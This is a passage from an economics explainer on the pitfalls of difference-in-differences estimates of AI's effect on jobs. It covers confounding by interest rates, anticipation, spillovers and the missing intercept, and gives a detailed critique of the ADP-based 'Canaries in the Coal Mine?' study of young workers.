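The occupation effect $\alpha_o$ and the period effect $\delta_t$ are the same as before, and $\beta$ is the true effect of AI on a fully exposed occupation relative to an unexposed one. $F_t$ is a factor that everyone in the economy faces, such as the central bank's policy rate in percent. The sensitivity $\lambda_o$ is the change in the occupation's employment, in log points, when $F_t$ rises by one point.

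Take each occupation's average after the release and subtract its average before. The occupation effect cancels:

$$\Delta Y_o = \Delta\delta + \beta X_o + \lambda_o\,\Delta F + \Delta\varepsilon_o$$

Sensitivity may be related to exposure, so write $\lambda_o = \lambda_0 + \kappa X_o + u_o$. Here $\lambda_0$ is the sensitivity of an unexposed occupation, $\kappa$ is the slope of sensitivity on exposure, and $u_o$ is whatever part of sensitivity is unrelated to exposure. Substituting gives

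$$\Delta Y_o = (\Delta\delta + \lambda_0\Delta F) + (\beta + \kappa\,\Delta F)\,X_o + \text{noise}$$

The regression measures how $\Delta Y_o$ varies with $X_o$, so its estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \beta + \kappa\,\Delta F$$

The error is $\kappa\,\Delta F$, the extra sensitivity of exposed occupations multiplied by the change in the factor. Suppose interest rates average 1 percent before the release and 5 percent after it, and AI has no effect. For each percentage point that interest rates rise, unexposed occupations lose 0.5 log points of employment, and fully exposed ones lose 0.75 more.

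| | Unexposed | Fully exposed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change per point of interest rate, log points | −0.50 | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| Change when rates rise by 4 points, log points | −2 | −5 | −3 |

An economist who ran the regression would find that AI had reduced employment in exposed occupations by 3 log points.

The period effect removes the 2 log points that both groups lost. It can't remove the other 3, because it takes a single value for all occupations in a period. The error therefore depends on the difference in sensitivity between the groups, not on the average. If unexposed occupations lost 2 log points for each percentage point that interest rates rose and fully exposed ones lost 2.75, the recession would be much worse and the error would still be −3. To show that higher rates biased a study of AI, a critic needs evidence that they slowed hiring substantially more in exposed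 jobs, not just that they slowed hiring in general. For a 4-point rise in rates to account for an entire estimate of −10, fully exposed occupations would have to lose 2.5 log points more per percentage point than unexposed ones.

More data does not shrink this error. A payroll file with millions of workers gives a precise estimate of $\beta + \kappa\,\Delta F$, and its standard error measures only the noise around that sum.

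Chen and colleagues seem to have run into a real case, with the sign reversed. Their plain difference-in-differences, on data starting in 2010, estimated that ChatGPT raised unemployment in exposed occupations by about 1.2 percentage points. They did not believe this estimate because unemployment in the two groups had already been moving differently before the release. A likely explanation is that $F$ here is the weakness of the job market, which was severe in 2010 and again in 2020 but mild after 2022. Unemployment in less exposed occupations rises more in a slump and falls more afterward, so exposed occupations look worse by comparison when the slump ends. They then used synthetic difference-in-differences, which gave extra weight to the less exposed occupations whose earlier unemployment path resembled that of the exposed ones, and the estimated effect became negligible.

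$F$ can also be a change in how the data are recorded. The same study takes earnings from the CPS. Until April 2024, officials recorded any weekly pay above $2,884 as $2,884. Since then they have assigned the highest earners the average for the top 3 percent. That change raises average recorded earnings in well-paid occupations even if nobody got a raise, and hardly affects low-paid occupations such as dishwashing. Chen and her co-authors report a sharp increase in exposed occupations' earnings in 2024 and 2025, and some of it may come from the new rule.

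When several factors change, the errors add up to $\kappa_1\Delta F_1 + \kappa_2\Delta F_2 + \dots$, and they may reinforce or offset each other. An economist can try to remove them by adding controls. If office jobs are sensitive to interest rates because they employ many graduates, controlling for each occupation's share of graduates removes that part of $\kappa$. Comparing each occupation only with others in its own major group can remove more of the error, because interest rates probably affect two office jobs more similarly than an office job and a roofing job. But this comparison discards the three quarters of the variation in Dominski, Boes and Lee's exposure measure that lies between major groups.

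Adding the interest rate as a second treatment does not fully solve the problem either. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments*, show that when effects vary across groups, the coefficient on one treatment can include part of the effect of another. Leaving the second treatment out also causes bias, sometimes a smaller one, and this can happen even if the two treatments are uncorrelated.

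### What should happen when rates fall

The formula gives a prediction that distinguishes interest rates from AI. In an event study, the gap in period $k$ relative to the base period $b$ is

$$\theta_k = \beta_k + \kappa\,(F_k - F_b)$$

If rates caused the gap, it should close as rates come down, whereas a gap caused by AI should stay or widen, since the models keep improving. In the next table, the sensitivity is still $\kappa = -0.75$, AI has no effect, and rates rise to 5 percent and then return to 1.

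| | Base year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate, percent | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Gap if employers respond at once | 0 | −3 | −3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Gap if they respond half this year, half the next | 0 | −1.5 | −3 | −2.25 | −0.75 |
| Gap if the lost jobs never return | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Gap if high rates slow growth each year | 0 | −3 | −6 | −7.5 | −7.5 |

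Only the first response closes half the gap when rates are halfway back to normal. With a delay, the gap widens in year 2 although rates are steady, and some of it remains in year 4 when rates are back to normal. The last row assumes that exposed occupations lose another 0.75 log points of growth each year for every point that rates are above 1 percent. The gap then widens in year 3 while rates are falling, much as it would if AI were spreading.

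Higher interest rates could plausibly have delayed or lasting effects on hiring. A company that stopped taking trainees in one year has fewer experienced juniors two years later, and one that moved its support desk abroad when money was tight may not bring it back. If the gap closed soon after rates fell, it would be hard to attribute the gap to AI, which had not become any less capable. If it stayed open, that would rule out a quick and reversible response to interest rates, but not a slow or permanent one.

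Pooling the periods blurs the test further. If the response is immediate, the gap averaged over all four years is −1.9, even though the actual gap has closed by year 4.

### No anticipation

AI must also have had no effect in the base period, so $Y_{o0}(X_o) = Y_{o0}(0)$ for every occupation. This means nobody changed their hiring before the dividing line because of the AI that came after it.

An insurer's managers might see a demonstration of AI agents in the fall of 2025, stop hiring claims clerks at once, and buy the software the following spring. If exposed occupations lose 2 log points through such decisions before January 2026 and 4 more afterward, a comparison across January shows a loss of 4, although the total effect is 6. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard advice to date the treatment from the announcement if people respond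 to it. That is easy for a law passed on a known day, but AI has no single announcement date, because employers form their expectations at different times and revise them with every new model. The assumption that employers do not respond before the treatment date is fairly safe for the release of ChatGPT, which few of them saw coming, but much weaker for reasoning models and agents, which arrived after years of public predictions.

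Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, object to the usual way of writing the assumption. Read literally, it means that a later event cannot change earlier outcomes, which is true of any event. What economists are really worried about is the effect of *knowing* that the event is coming. They therefore introduce a variable $P$, which is 1 if there is a plan to adopt a policy, and require that

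$$E[\,Y_0^{\,p=1} \mid P=1\,] = E[\,Y_0^{\,p=0} \mid P=1\,]$$

The assumption is that, among the places that had such a plan, the plan made no difference on average to the outcome before it took effect. This could fail when a US state applies to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance program, because insurers might change their premiums when they learn of the application, long before anyone gains coverage.

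Applied to AI, their distinction separates two effects that people often confuse: that of AI systems doing work, and that of employers' beliefs about what those systems will do. If a manager turns down a graduate because the manager overestimates next year's software, the graduate has lost a job because of the second effect, not the first. An economist has to decide which effect to estimate before deciding whether early cuts belong in the base period.

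Anticipation also makes it harder to interpret a decline that began before the release. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) points out that an early divergence may come from anticipation, a failure of parallel trends, or both. The two explanations require opposite corrections. Suppose employment in exposed occupations falls by 2 log points relative to others in the year before a release and by 4 in the year after. If employers were preparing for AI, the full effect is 6 points. If the earlier fall was an unrelated decline that would have continued at the same pace, the effect is 2 points.

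### No spillovers between occupations

A further assumption is that an occupation's employment depends on its own exposure and not on anyone else's:

$$Y_{o1}(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_N) = Y_{o1}(x_o)$$

Baker and colleagues' example, on Medicaid and deaths, assumes that an expansion in neighboring counties doesn't affect deaths in a given county. This kind of assumption is harder to defend for occupations than for counties, which are at least some distance apart, because occupations share a labor market and people who can't find work in one look in another.

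The invented occupations in the first table have 500,000 exposed jobs and 800,000 less exposed ones. If AI eliminates 25,000 of the exposed jobs, and 10,000 of the people affected take less exposed jobs that would not otherwise have existed, exposed employment falls by 5.1 log points and less exposed employment rises by 1.2, so the estimate is −6.4. Applying that estimate to the 500,000 exposed jobs would give a loss of about 31,000. That is more than the 25,000 exposed jobs actually lost, and about twice the economy's net loss of 15,000.

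Other spillovers bias the estimate toward zero. If the 25,000 people stop eating out, and restaurants and shops cut 8,000 jobs, the less exposed group shrinks by 1 log point. The estimate is then −4.1, although AI has eliminated 33,000 jobs in total. AI can also create demand for less exposed work. For example, the construction workers who build data centers are in one of the least exposed occupational groups, and some of their jobs exist because of AI.

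In the month-to-month records that Dominski, Boes and Lee used, the number of workers under 30 who left more exposed occupations each month fell slightly, by 0.21 per 100 workers for each standard deviation of exposure change (standard error 0.52). The number who arrived from other occupations did not change, but the number who arrived from unemployment or from outside the labor force fell by 0.50 per 100 (standard error 0.27). These figures give no sign of young workers leaving exposed jobs for others, but they are imprecise. They also leave out an important group, young people who take other work because they can't get an exposed job in the first place, such as a 22-year-old who becomes a nursing assistant because no call center will hire her.

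The comparison group contributes a lot to these estimates. In Dominski, Boes and Lee's analysis of young workers without a degree, registered nurses contribute as much to the estimated decline as customer service representatives do, although the number of young nurses without a degree grew. If an aging population created those nursing jobs, their growth may show how employment in other occupations would have changed without AI, or it may be specific to healthcare. If young people went into nursing because AI had eliminated office jobs, part of the growth is an effect of AI, and the estimate counts the same people twice, as a loss in office work and a gain in nursing.

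### When every occupation has some exposure

Parallel trends is enough to estimate the effect of AI if some occupations have no exposure. Callaway and colleagues prove that subtracting the change in an unexposed group from the change in a group with exposure $x$ then gives the average effect of exposure $x$ on that group. They also prove that parallel trends is not enough for comparing more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, which is the comparison economists have to make when they study AI.

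Write $T(x \mid x')$ for the effect that exposure $x$ would have on occupations whose actual exposure is $x'$. For a high level $h$ and a low level $l$, parallel trends implies that the difference between the two groups' changes is

$$T(h \mid h) - T(l \mid l) = \underbrace{T(h \mid h) - T(l \mid h)}_{\text{effect of the extra exposure}} + \underbrace{T(l \mid h) - T(l \mid l)}_{\text{selection bias}}$$

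The last part, which Callaway and his co-authors call selection bias, is the difference between the effect low exposure would have on the highly exposed group and the effect it has on the less exposed group. It is zero only if low exposure would have the same effect on both groups.

For example, suppose that clerks have an exposure of 0.6 and lose 6 log points because of AI, but would have lost 4 at an exposure of 0.3. Nurses have an exposure of 0.3 and lose 1. The difference between the groups is −5 log points. Only 2 of those 5 points come from clerks' higher exposure, and the other 3 appear because clerks are easier to replace than nurses at the same exposure. Parallel trends holds in this example, since both groups would have changed equally without AI.

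To interpret the whole difference as the effect of more exposure, economists need what Callaway and his co-authors call strong parallel trends:

$$E[\,Y_{o1}(x) - Y_{o0}(0) \mid X_o > 0\,] = E[\,Y_{o1}(x) - Y_{o0}(0) \mid X_o = x\,]$$

The right side is the change that occupations with exposure $x$ actually went through. The left side is the average change that *all* exposed occupations would have gone through at exposure $x$. The change for nurses at 0.3 must therefore be a good guide to the average change for clerks, lawyers and programmers if they were at 0.3. Dominski, Boes and Lee give a reason to doubt this assumption, which is that the same score can mean different things for different workers even within one occupation, depending on how employers divide up the tasks. No study of the years before ChatGPT can test the assumption, because those years contain no information about how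 occupations respond to a chatbot.

Fitting a single straight line through all occupations causes a separate problem, because the regression coefficient gives more weight to occupations whose exposure is far from the average. Suppose three equally large groups with exposures of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 have employment changes of 0, 0 and −6 log points. The slope is −10 per unit of exposure. If the changes are instead 0, −6 and −6, the slope is still −10, because the middle group's exposure equals the average and so has no influence on the slope. The coefficient is therefore the same whether AI affects only the most exposed third of the workforce or two thirds of it.

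Callaway and his co-authors found effects of this kind when they reanalyzed a study of a 1983 change in US hospital subsidies. Hospitals that treated more Medicare patients received a larger dose of the reform. The standard regression understated the reform's overall effect on the ratio of capital to labor. They put that effect at about 18 percent, 1.5 times the comparable regression estimate. The regression coefficient also shrank by 78 percent when they left out the hospitals with no dose. In a study of AI, including or excluding a few occupations near the bottom of the exposure range could therefore change the result considerably.

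Economists can rank occupations by AI exposure and estimate a separate change for each fifth, as Brynjolfsson and his co-authors did with payroll records, to see whether the decline is gradual or confined to the most exposed fifth. This avoids assuming a straight-line relationship but does not remove the selection bias.

The score also has to measure the same thing for every occupation, and scores based on records of AI use may not. *Who Uses AI?* keeps the regression fixed and changes only the source of those records. With the earliest data from Anthropic's consumer product, employment is 0.12 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure, and with the latest data it is 0.22 points lower. With data from Anthropic's business customers, more exposed occupations have higher employment instead. The estimates differ because the mix of users differs. Computer and mathematical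 occupations produce 32 percent of the consumer conversations and 52 percent of the business ones, but make up 3.4 percent of US employment.

### Why a relative estimate does not give a national total

Even if all of these assumptions held, $\theta$ would not measure how many jobs AI has added to or removed from the economy. Suppose that AI changes employment in an occupation by $g + \beta X_o$ log points, where $g$ is the same for every occupation. The average effect across the economy is roughly $g + \beta\bar X$, where $\bar X$ is the average exposure of workers. But because $g$ does not vary across occupations, the regression assigns it to the period effect, together with the effects of interest rates, immigration and anything else common to all occupations that month.

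With $\beta = -10$ and an average exposure of 0.4, AI has reduced total employment by 4 log points if $g$ is zero. If AI has made the country richer and raised demand for all kinds of work, so that $g$ is 6, it has increased total employment by 2 log points. If laid-off office workers have cut their spending and $g$ is −2, AI has reduced total employment by 6 log points. The regression gives −10 in all three cases because it can't estimate $g$. Macroeconomists call this the missing intercept problem.

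Policy can also change $g$. If AI weakened hiring, the Federal Reserve might cut interest rates to support employment, and jobs would increase in occupations that AI had not directly affected. The period effect would absorb that increase.

For the same reason, an estimate near zero does not show that AI has had no effect on total employment. Dominski, Boes and Lee's figure for workers of all ages (−1.89 log points per standard deviation) covers the whole workforce but still compares occupations with one another. If AI had raised or lowered employment by 5 percent in every occupation, the figure would be the same.

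To get a national number, economists have to add assumptions from outside the comparison. The simplest is that AI had no effect on the least exposed occupations, which sets $g$ to zero and rules out every spillover described above. Another option is to build a model of the whole economy, with assumptions about how much demand grows when services become cheaper and how easily workers change occupations. The answer then depends on those assumptions as much as on the employment data.

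## Young workers in US payroll records

The best-known relative estimate of this kind comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, first released in August 2025. It found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to others. Chow (2025) reported this in TIME on 26 August as a sign that AI was harming young people's job prospects. The paper's headline figure rose to 16 percent in November 2025 and to 19 percent in August 2026. The first two figures come from a regression within firms and the third from a raw comparison, so together they do not show a single gap widening steadily.

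### The sample and the five groups

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow firms that ran their payroll through ADP in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes only full-time workers under 70, about 3.5 to 5 million people a month. In the paper's November 2025 version, 250,000 to 350,000 of them were aged 22 to 25. The CPS, by contrast, includes between 23 and 48 software developers of that age in a month. A smaller group of firms has records going back to January 2018, before the pandemic.

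Using the same firms throughout prevents growth in ADP's client list from being counted as job growth, but it also limits the sample to firms that survived. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1 percent in the official payroll count. The sample has too many manufacturers and wholesalers, too few shops and restaurants, and hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees.

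The economists rank occupations by the β score from *GPTs are GPTs* and divide them into fifths.

| Fifth | Some large occupations in the sample |
|---|---|
| 1 (least exposed) | Warehouse laborers, housekeepers, home health aides |
| 2 | Nursing assistants, restaurant cooks, cashiers |
| 3 | Registered nurses, retail salespersons, truck drivers |
| 4 | Sales managers, lawyers, hotel desk clerks |
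| 5 (most exposed) | Customer service representatives, accountants, software developers |

ADP's research staff assign more than 7,000 job titles to official occupations, and some of their choices are odd. Chief executives are the largest occupation in the most exposed fifth, ahead of customer service representatives, which can't be right for a sample of ordinary firms.

About 30 percent of workers have no job title. In 2025 the economists dropped them. In 2026 they assigned each one the worker's most recent known occupation or, if there was none, the next one on record. With both steps, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 12 percent below its November 2022 level by June 2026. Without them, it was 8 percent below. One possible reason is that someone who joined without a title in 2026 has few later records to copy from, so the second step adds more workers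 to the early months than to the last ones. That would lower measured growth in every fifth, so part of the error would cancel out in a comparison between fifths.

### Working out the 19 percent

The 19 percent gap compares an 11 percent fall in young workers' employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations with a 10 percent rise in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations in November 2022, there were 89 by June 2026. There would have been 110 if their employment had grown as it did in the other three fifths. Measured the same way, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

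The 19 percent is much larger than the overall fall in young employment, which was only 2 percent. The two most exposed fifths of occupations held 57 percent of the sample's young workers in November 2022. For every 100 young workers at that date, employment in those occupations fell from 57 to about 51, while employment in the other occupations rose from 43 to about 47. Counting 10 to 12 jobs per 100 as missing assumes that, without AI, offices would have added young workers as fast as hospitals and warehouses did.

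### What the within-firm regression removes

The earlier headlines came from a stricter comparison, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, estimate separately for each age group:

$$\ln E[y_{fqt}] = \alpha_{fq} + \beta_{ft} + \sum_{j \neq 1}\sum_{k \neq b} \gamma_{jk}\,\mathbf{1}[q=j]\,\mathbf{1}[t=k]$$

Here $y_{fqt}$ is the number of workers of that age whom firm $f$ employs in exposure fifth $q$ in month $t$, and $b$ is the base month, October 2022 in that version and November 2022 in the later one. The firm-fifth effect $\alpha_{fq}$ absorbs the usual size of each group, such as an insurer's normal number of young claims clerks. The firm-time effect $\beta_{ft}$, which has one value for each firm in each month, absorbs anything that changed all of the firm's young staff by the same proportion, such as a lost contract or a general hiring freeze. The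 coefficient $\gamma_{jk}$ measures the change in a firm's young employment in fifth $j$ since the base month, relative to the change in the least exposed fifth. The economists use a Poisson regression, a method for counts, because many firms have no young workers in some groups in some months and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Two invented employers show what the firm-time effects do.

| Young workers, 2022 → 2026 | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth |
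|---|---|---|
| Software company | 100 → 80 | 10 → 8 |
| Hospital chain | 20 → 24 | 200 → 240 |
| Both together | 120 → 104 | 210 → 248 |

In the bottom row, exposed employment fell by 13 percent and less exposed employment grew by 18 percent, a shortfall of 27 percent by the method used above. But the software company cut both groups by a fifth and the hospital chain expanded both by a fifth, so the within-firm estimate is zero. The whole raw gap arises because exposed young people worked mostly at the employer that shrank.

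Suppose instead that the software company cut its programmers by 30 percent and its cleaners by 10 percent. The regression would show a decline in exposed work whether the company had bought AI tools or had hired too many programmers in 2021. In the error formula $\kappa\,\Delta F$, firm-time effects remove the part of $\kappa$ that arises because exposed people work at more sensitive firms, but not the part that arises because a firm under pressure treats its exposed staff differently.

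Firm-time effects can also remove some of AI's effect on employment. If a company loses customers to a chatbot and shrinks in every department, the regression treats the shrinkage as a firm-wide shock. Firms whose young staff all fall in the same fifth of AI exposure contribute nothing to the estimate, because they have no second group for comparison.

The November 2025 version reported a gap of 15 log points for the most exposed fifth, which it also gave as 16 percent. A fall of 15 log points is 14 percent, since $e^{-0.15} = 0.86$. The 16 percent is the same gap relative to the lower level instead of the higher one, since $e^{0.15} = 1.16$. Likewise, the August 2025 estimate of 11.7 log points is a fall of 11 percent, although the headline figure was 13 percent.

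In the raw figures, exposed young workers fall behind from about the start of 2023, but with firm-time effects the decline becomes notable only in 2024. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, attribute the earlier decline at least partly to causes other than AI. The later start better fits the slow spread of AI among firms. But the 19 percent figure is raw, so it still includes the effects of those other causes in 2023.

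### Why the headline changed

For the 2026 version, the economists improved the matching of ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores, filled in missing occupations and added eleven months of data. The raw pattern remained, but the within-firm result for the most exposed fifth did not hold up well. The table gives estimates for workers aged 22 to 25, in log points relative to the least exposed fifth. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true difference were zero, and economists usually look for a value below 0.05.

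| | Fourth fifth | Most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version, firms with at least 10 young workers | −10.5 (p = 0.02) | −11.7 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026 version, same rules | −12.8 (p = 0.02) | −5.3 (p = 0.26) |
| August 2026 version, nearly all usable firms | −11.3 (p = 0.003) | −6.8 (p = 0.03) |

Under the same rules, the estimate for the most exposed fifth fell by more than half, while the raw shortfall grew from 15 to 19 percent. The decline is now largest in the second most exposed fifth, which contains managers and desk clerks, and smaller in the most exposed fifth, which contains programmers and customer service staff. If AI were replacing young workers in proportion to their exposure, the most exposed fifth should show the larger decline, although β is a crude ranking and neighboring fifths may not differ much.

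Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the within-firm estimates have become more sensitive to specification, and that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. They say they now lead with the raw divergence because it requires no modeling choices. The arithmetic requires none, but the result still depends on choices about which fifths to pool, which month to start from and how to handle missing occupations. The raw figure, which they call descriptive, is also easier to misread as an effect of AI because it controls for nothing.

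### Fewer hires, not more departures

The number of young workers in an occupation can fall because employers hire fewer people or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm that did not employ that person the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from a firm. To get yearly rates, they add up each over twelve months and divide by the headcount a year earlier. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth, so layoffs do not explain the employment gap between them. The gap comes from hiring rates, which diverged between the two groups after 2022.

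The number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls quickly when hiring slows because the age range is so narrow. If their ages are spread evenly across the four years, a quarter of them turn 26 each year, so an employer can lose much of the group in a short time without dismissing anyone.

A general hiring slowdown could produce this pattern without AI. Exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree, so a larger share of their workers enter the labor market at 22 or later. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these jobs therefore depends more on new hires. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors respond that a similar gap appears in occupations where few workers have degrees and among people aged 18 to 21. In both groups, exposed and less exposed jobs depend on new hires to a more similar extent. The evidence from occupations with few degree holders is stronger, because the 18-to-21 group is small and its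 employment is volatile.

The same mechanism weakens what seems to be the study's best control group, older workers in exposed occupations. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent, which suggests that those occupations were not in trouble as such. But when employers stop recruiting and keep their existing staff, older workers keep their jobs whatever caused the freeze.

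Pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations. Changes in starting salaries for young new hires had no clear relationship with exposure. But the records cover only base salary, leaving out the bonuses, commissions and stock that matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

### Automating and complementary use

The economists use the Anthropic Economic Index to examine the mechanism more closely. Anthropic's model Claude classifies its own conversations with users by task and type for the index. In "automative" conversations, the user hands over a whole task or keeps pasting in error messages until the code works. In "augmentative" conversations, which the economists call complementary use, the user refines a draft with the model, asks it to explain something or has it check finished work.

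They then relate each occupation's employment change from November 2022 to June 2026 to its automating share, complementary share and total use together. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew 9.8 percentage points less in occupations with an automating share one standard deviation higher (standard error 1.8). The corresponding difference for the complementary share was +1.6 points (2.1), indistinguishable from zero. The automation difference shrinks to −3.6 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and to less than one point for those over 40. With usage data from September 2025 to April 2026 in place of the March 2025 release, the automation difference for the youngest group is −8.4 points.

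Brynjolfsson and his co-authors regard this as their most direct evidence on mechanism, and it is harder to attribute to a slump than the basic gap is. A rise in interest rates should not affect occupations differently according to whether people use a chatbot to finish a task or to learn about it. Still, the occupations where a high share of chatbot use is automating include accountants, receptionists and office supervisors. Employers have long been replacing that kind of work with ordinary software and moving it abroad, and this regression does not control for either.

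The usage shares are also unreliable for occupations that rarely appear in the conversations. General maintenance workers, for example, rank among those with the most complementary use in the March 2025 data. The results were similar when the economists dropped occupations with little use.

They also grouped states by how much their residents use Claude. Employment among the most exposed young workers fell about 19 percent in the states with the highest use, and fell least in the states with the lowest. An effect of AI would produce this pattern, but states with many Claude users are also likely to have many technology firms.

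### The gap before ChatGPT

The November 2025 version stated that exposure did not meaningfully predict young workers' employment before generative AI. The 2026 version gives a different account, based on firms with records since 2018. The figures below show the change from 2018–2019, in percentage points, in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed fifth.

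| 2018–2019 | Mid-2020 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +13 | about 0 | −17 |

The lockdowns destroyed in-person jobs and left office jobs mostly intact, so exposed occupations pulled ahead by about 13 points. They then lost that lead and fell 17 points behind, a total drop of 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of those points to the end of the pandemic boom. They argue that if the drop were only a return to normal, it would have stopped in late 2022, when the gap was back at its old level. The gap instead kept widening for more than three years, even after interest rates had started to fall.

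That argument assumes the gap would have settled at its old level, and the pace of the fall gives some reason to doubt this. The gap fell by 13 points in the roughly 29 months before ChatGPT's release (0.45 points a month) and by 17 points in the 43 months after it (0.40 points a month). If the earlier pace had continued, the gap would have reached −19 points by June 2026, a slightly larger fall than the actual one, leaving nothing for AI to explain. If the fall would have stopped at zero, all 17 points need another explanation. A straight continuation is an extreme assumption, because restaurants and shops could reopen only once. But the 17 points are an upper limit on what AI could explain only if nothing else was holding up exposed jobs, and the pace shows no visible break at the release date.

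### Education: confounder or channel

Controlling for occupations' interest-rate sensitivity or remote work changes the estimate little, but controlling for education changes it a lot. In the firms with records since 2018, employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth (standard error 3.6). Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points (standard error 5.3), which is only borderline significant. In the larger sample that starts in 2021, the same control reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which is no longer distinguishable from zero.

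The better figure depends on why education matters. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, or if employers had hired too many of them, education is a confounder and −0.09 is closer to the effect of AI. But AI may be best at the written, formal knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, a high graduate share would be part of what makes an occupation vulnerable, and controlling for it would remove some of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

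The data can't separate the effect of AI exposure from that of graduate share, because the two overlap too much. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a graduate share above 35 percent, so there are no graduate-heavy, unexposed occupations for comparison. The economists also scored every job title for how much it relies on written, formal knowledge. Young employment grew more slowly where the score was high, but that relationship, too, is no longer significant once they control for graduate share.

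In occupations where at least 70 percent of workers are graduates, employment of young workers fell overall and differed little by AI exposure, which points to a general problem with graduate hiring. In occupations where at most 30 percent are graduates, employment of young workers grew in the least exposed occupations and shrank in the most exposed, and the gap extends to workers up to age 30. A decline in the quality of graduates cannot explain this gap. The gap also agrees with the CPS estimates of Dominski, Boes and Lee, in which the decline was largest among young people without a degree.

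### A much smaller gap in a national survey

The economists check the ADP payroll sample against the American Community Survey (ACS), the Census Bureau's large annual household survey of the whole country. For workers aged 22 to 25, they compare employment growth from 2022 to 2024 in the most and least exposed fifths. The gap is −0.132 in the ADP sample and −0.022 in the ACS, with a 95 percent range from −0.055 to +0.011 for the ACS. Limiting the ACS to full-time employees, as in the payroll data, makes almost no difference.

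Part of the discrepancy may come from the survey. The Census Bureau revised its population estimates for 2024, mainly to count migration better, and that changed each respondent's weight. Without weights, the gap for full-time employees widens from −0.019 to −0.042, which is still only a third of the payroll figure.

The two sources differ most in some sectors and hardly at all in others. These are the gaps for full-time employees, in percentage points:

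| Sector | ACS | ADP sample |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Goods-producing | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Leisure and other services | −1.5 | −8.0 |
| Education, health and public administration | +24.5 | −7.4 |

The first sector employs 34 percent of young workers in the ADP sample but 22 percent in the ACS. This mismatch explains little of the difference, because weighting ADP's sector gaps by the ACS shares reduces the average gap only from about 13 points to about 11. Most of the difference lies within sectors, above all in education, health and government, where the change in survey weights also had its largest effect.

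Some exposed young people may also have found work at firms outside the sample, such as new or very small ones, in which case a move between employers would appear as a job loss in the payroll figures. The economists consider this a particular concern and warn against applying the size of their gap to the whole economy. The ACS data also stop in 2024, and the gap between the top and bottom fifths in the payroll sample has since grown to about 20 points. No survey of that size yet covers the period in which much of this divergence happened.

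## Interest rates and the hiring slowdown of 2022

The gap in the payroll records opened during the steepest run of interest-rate rises in four decades. The rises could explain the gap only if they cut hiring more in exposed occupations than in others.

### From a rate rise to a hiring freeze

The Federal Reserve sets a target range for the federal funds rate, which banks charge one another for overnight loans. When that rate rises, banks charge more for business loans, credit cards and mortgages. Households put off buying homes and cars, companies postpone projects they would have financed with debt, and investors put less money into start-ups whose profits lie years ahead. Employers then need fewer people than they had planned.

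Most employers respond first by hiring less, because leaving a post empty is cheaper than dismissing someone. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people, 3 percent of them leave each month, and employers replace them all. If employers cut hiring by a third in April, job advertisements fall at once, but employment falls by only 1 percent in the first month and by about 10 percent after a year. Job losses that become obvious in the winter may therefore have begun the previous spring.

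A hiring freeze mainly hurts people who need a job, such as new graduates, and does little harm to those who keep the job they have. It also reinforces itself, because workers are less willing to quit when vacancies are scarce, and fewer quits mean fewer vacancies for others. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, cite earlier research by John Haltiwanger, Henry Hyatt and Erika McEntarfer, who found that moves up the job ladder depend heavily on the business cycle, especially for young workers.

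### The path of the policy rate

The Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations* page lists each change in the target range. These are the main turning points.

| Date | Target range, percent |
|---|---|
| Before the first rise in March 2022 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT | 3.75 to 4 |
| July 2023, the peak | 5.25 to 5.5 |
| December 2024, after the first three cuts | 4.25 to 4.5 |
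| December 2025, after three more | 3.5 to 3.75 |
| September 2026, after a new rise | 3.75 to 4 |

The last of these moves was the first increase in more than three years, and all 12 voting members supported it, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026). The median forecast for 2026 inflation among the Fed's Board members and regional bank presidents, including those without a vote, was 3.7 percent. Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026) records a 10–2 vote to leave the range unchanged.

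Interest rates in early December 2026 are therefore where they were on the day ChatGPT appeared. They have not come close to the near-zero level of 2021 since then, so nobody can yet observe what would happen to exposed jobs if the tightening were fully undone.

### Job advertisements peaked too early for ChatGPT

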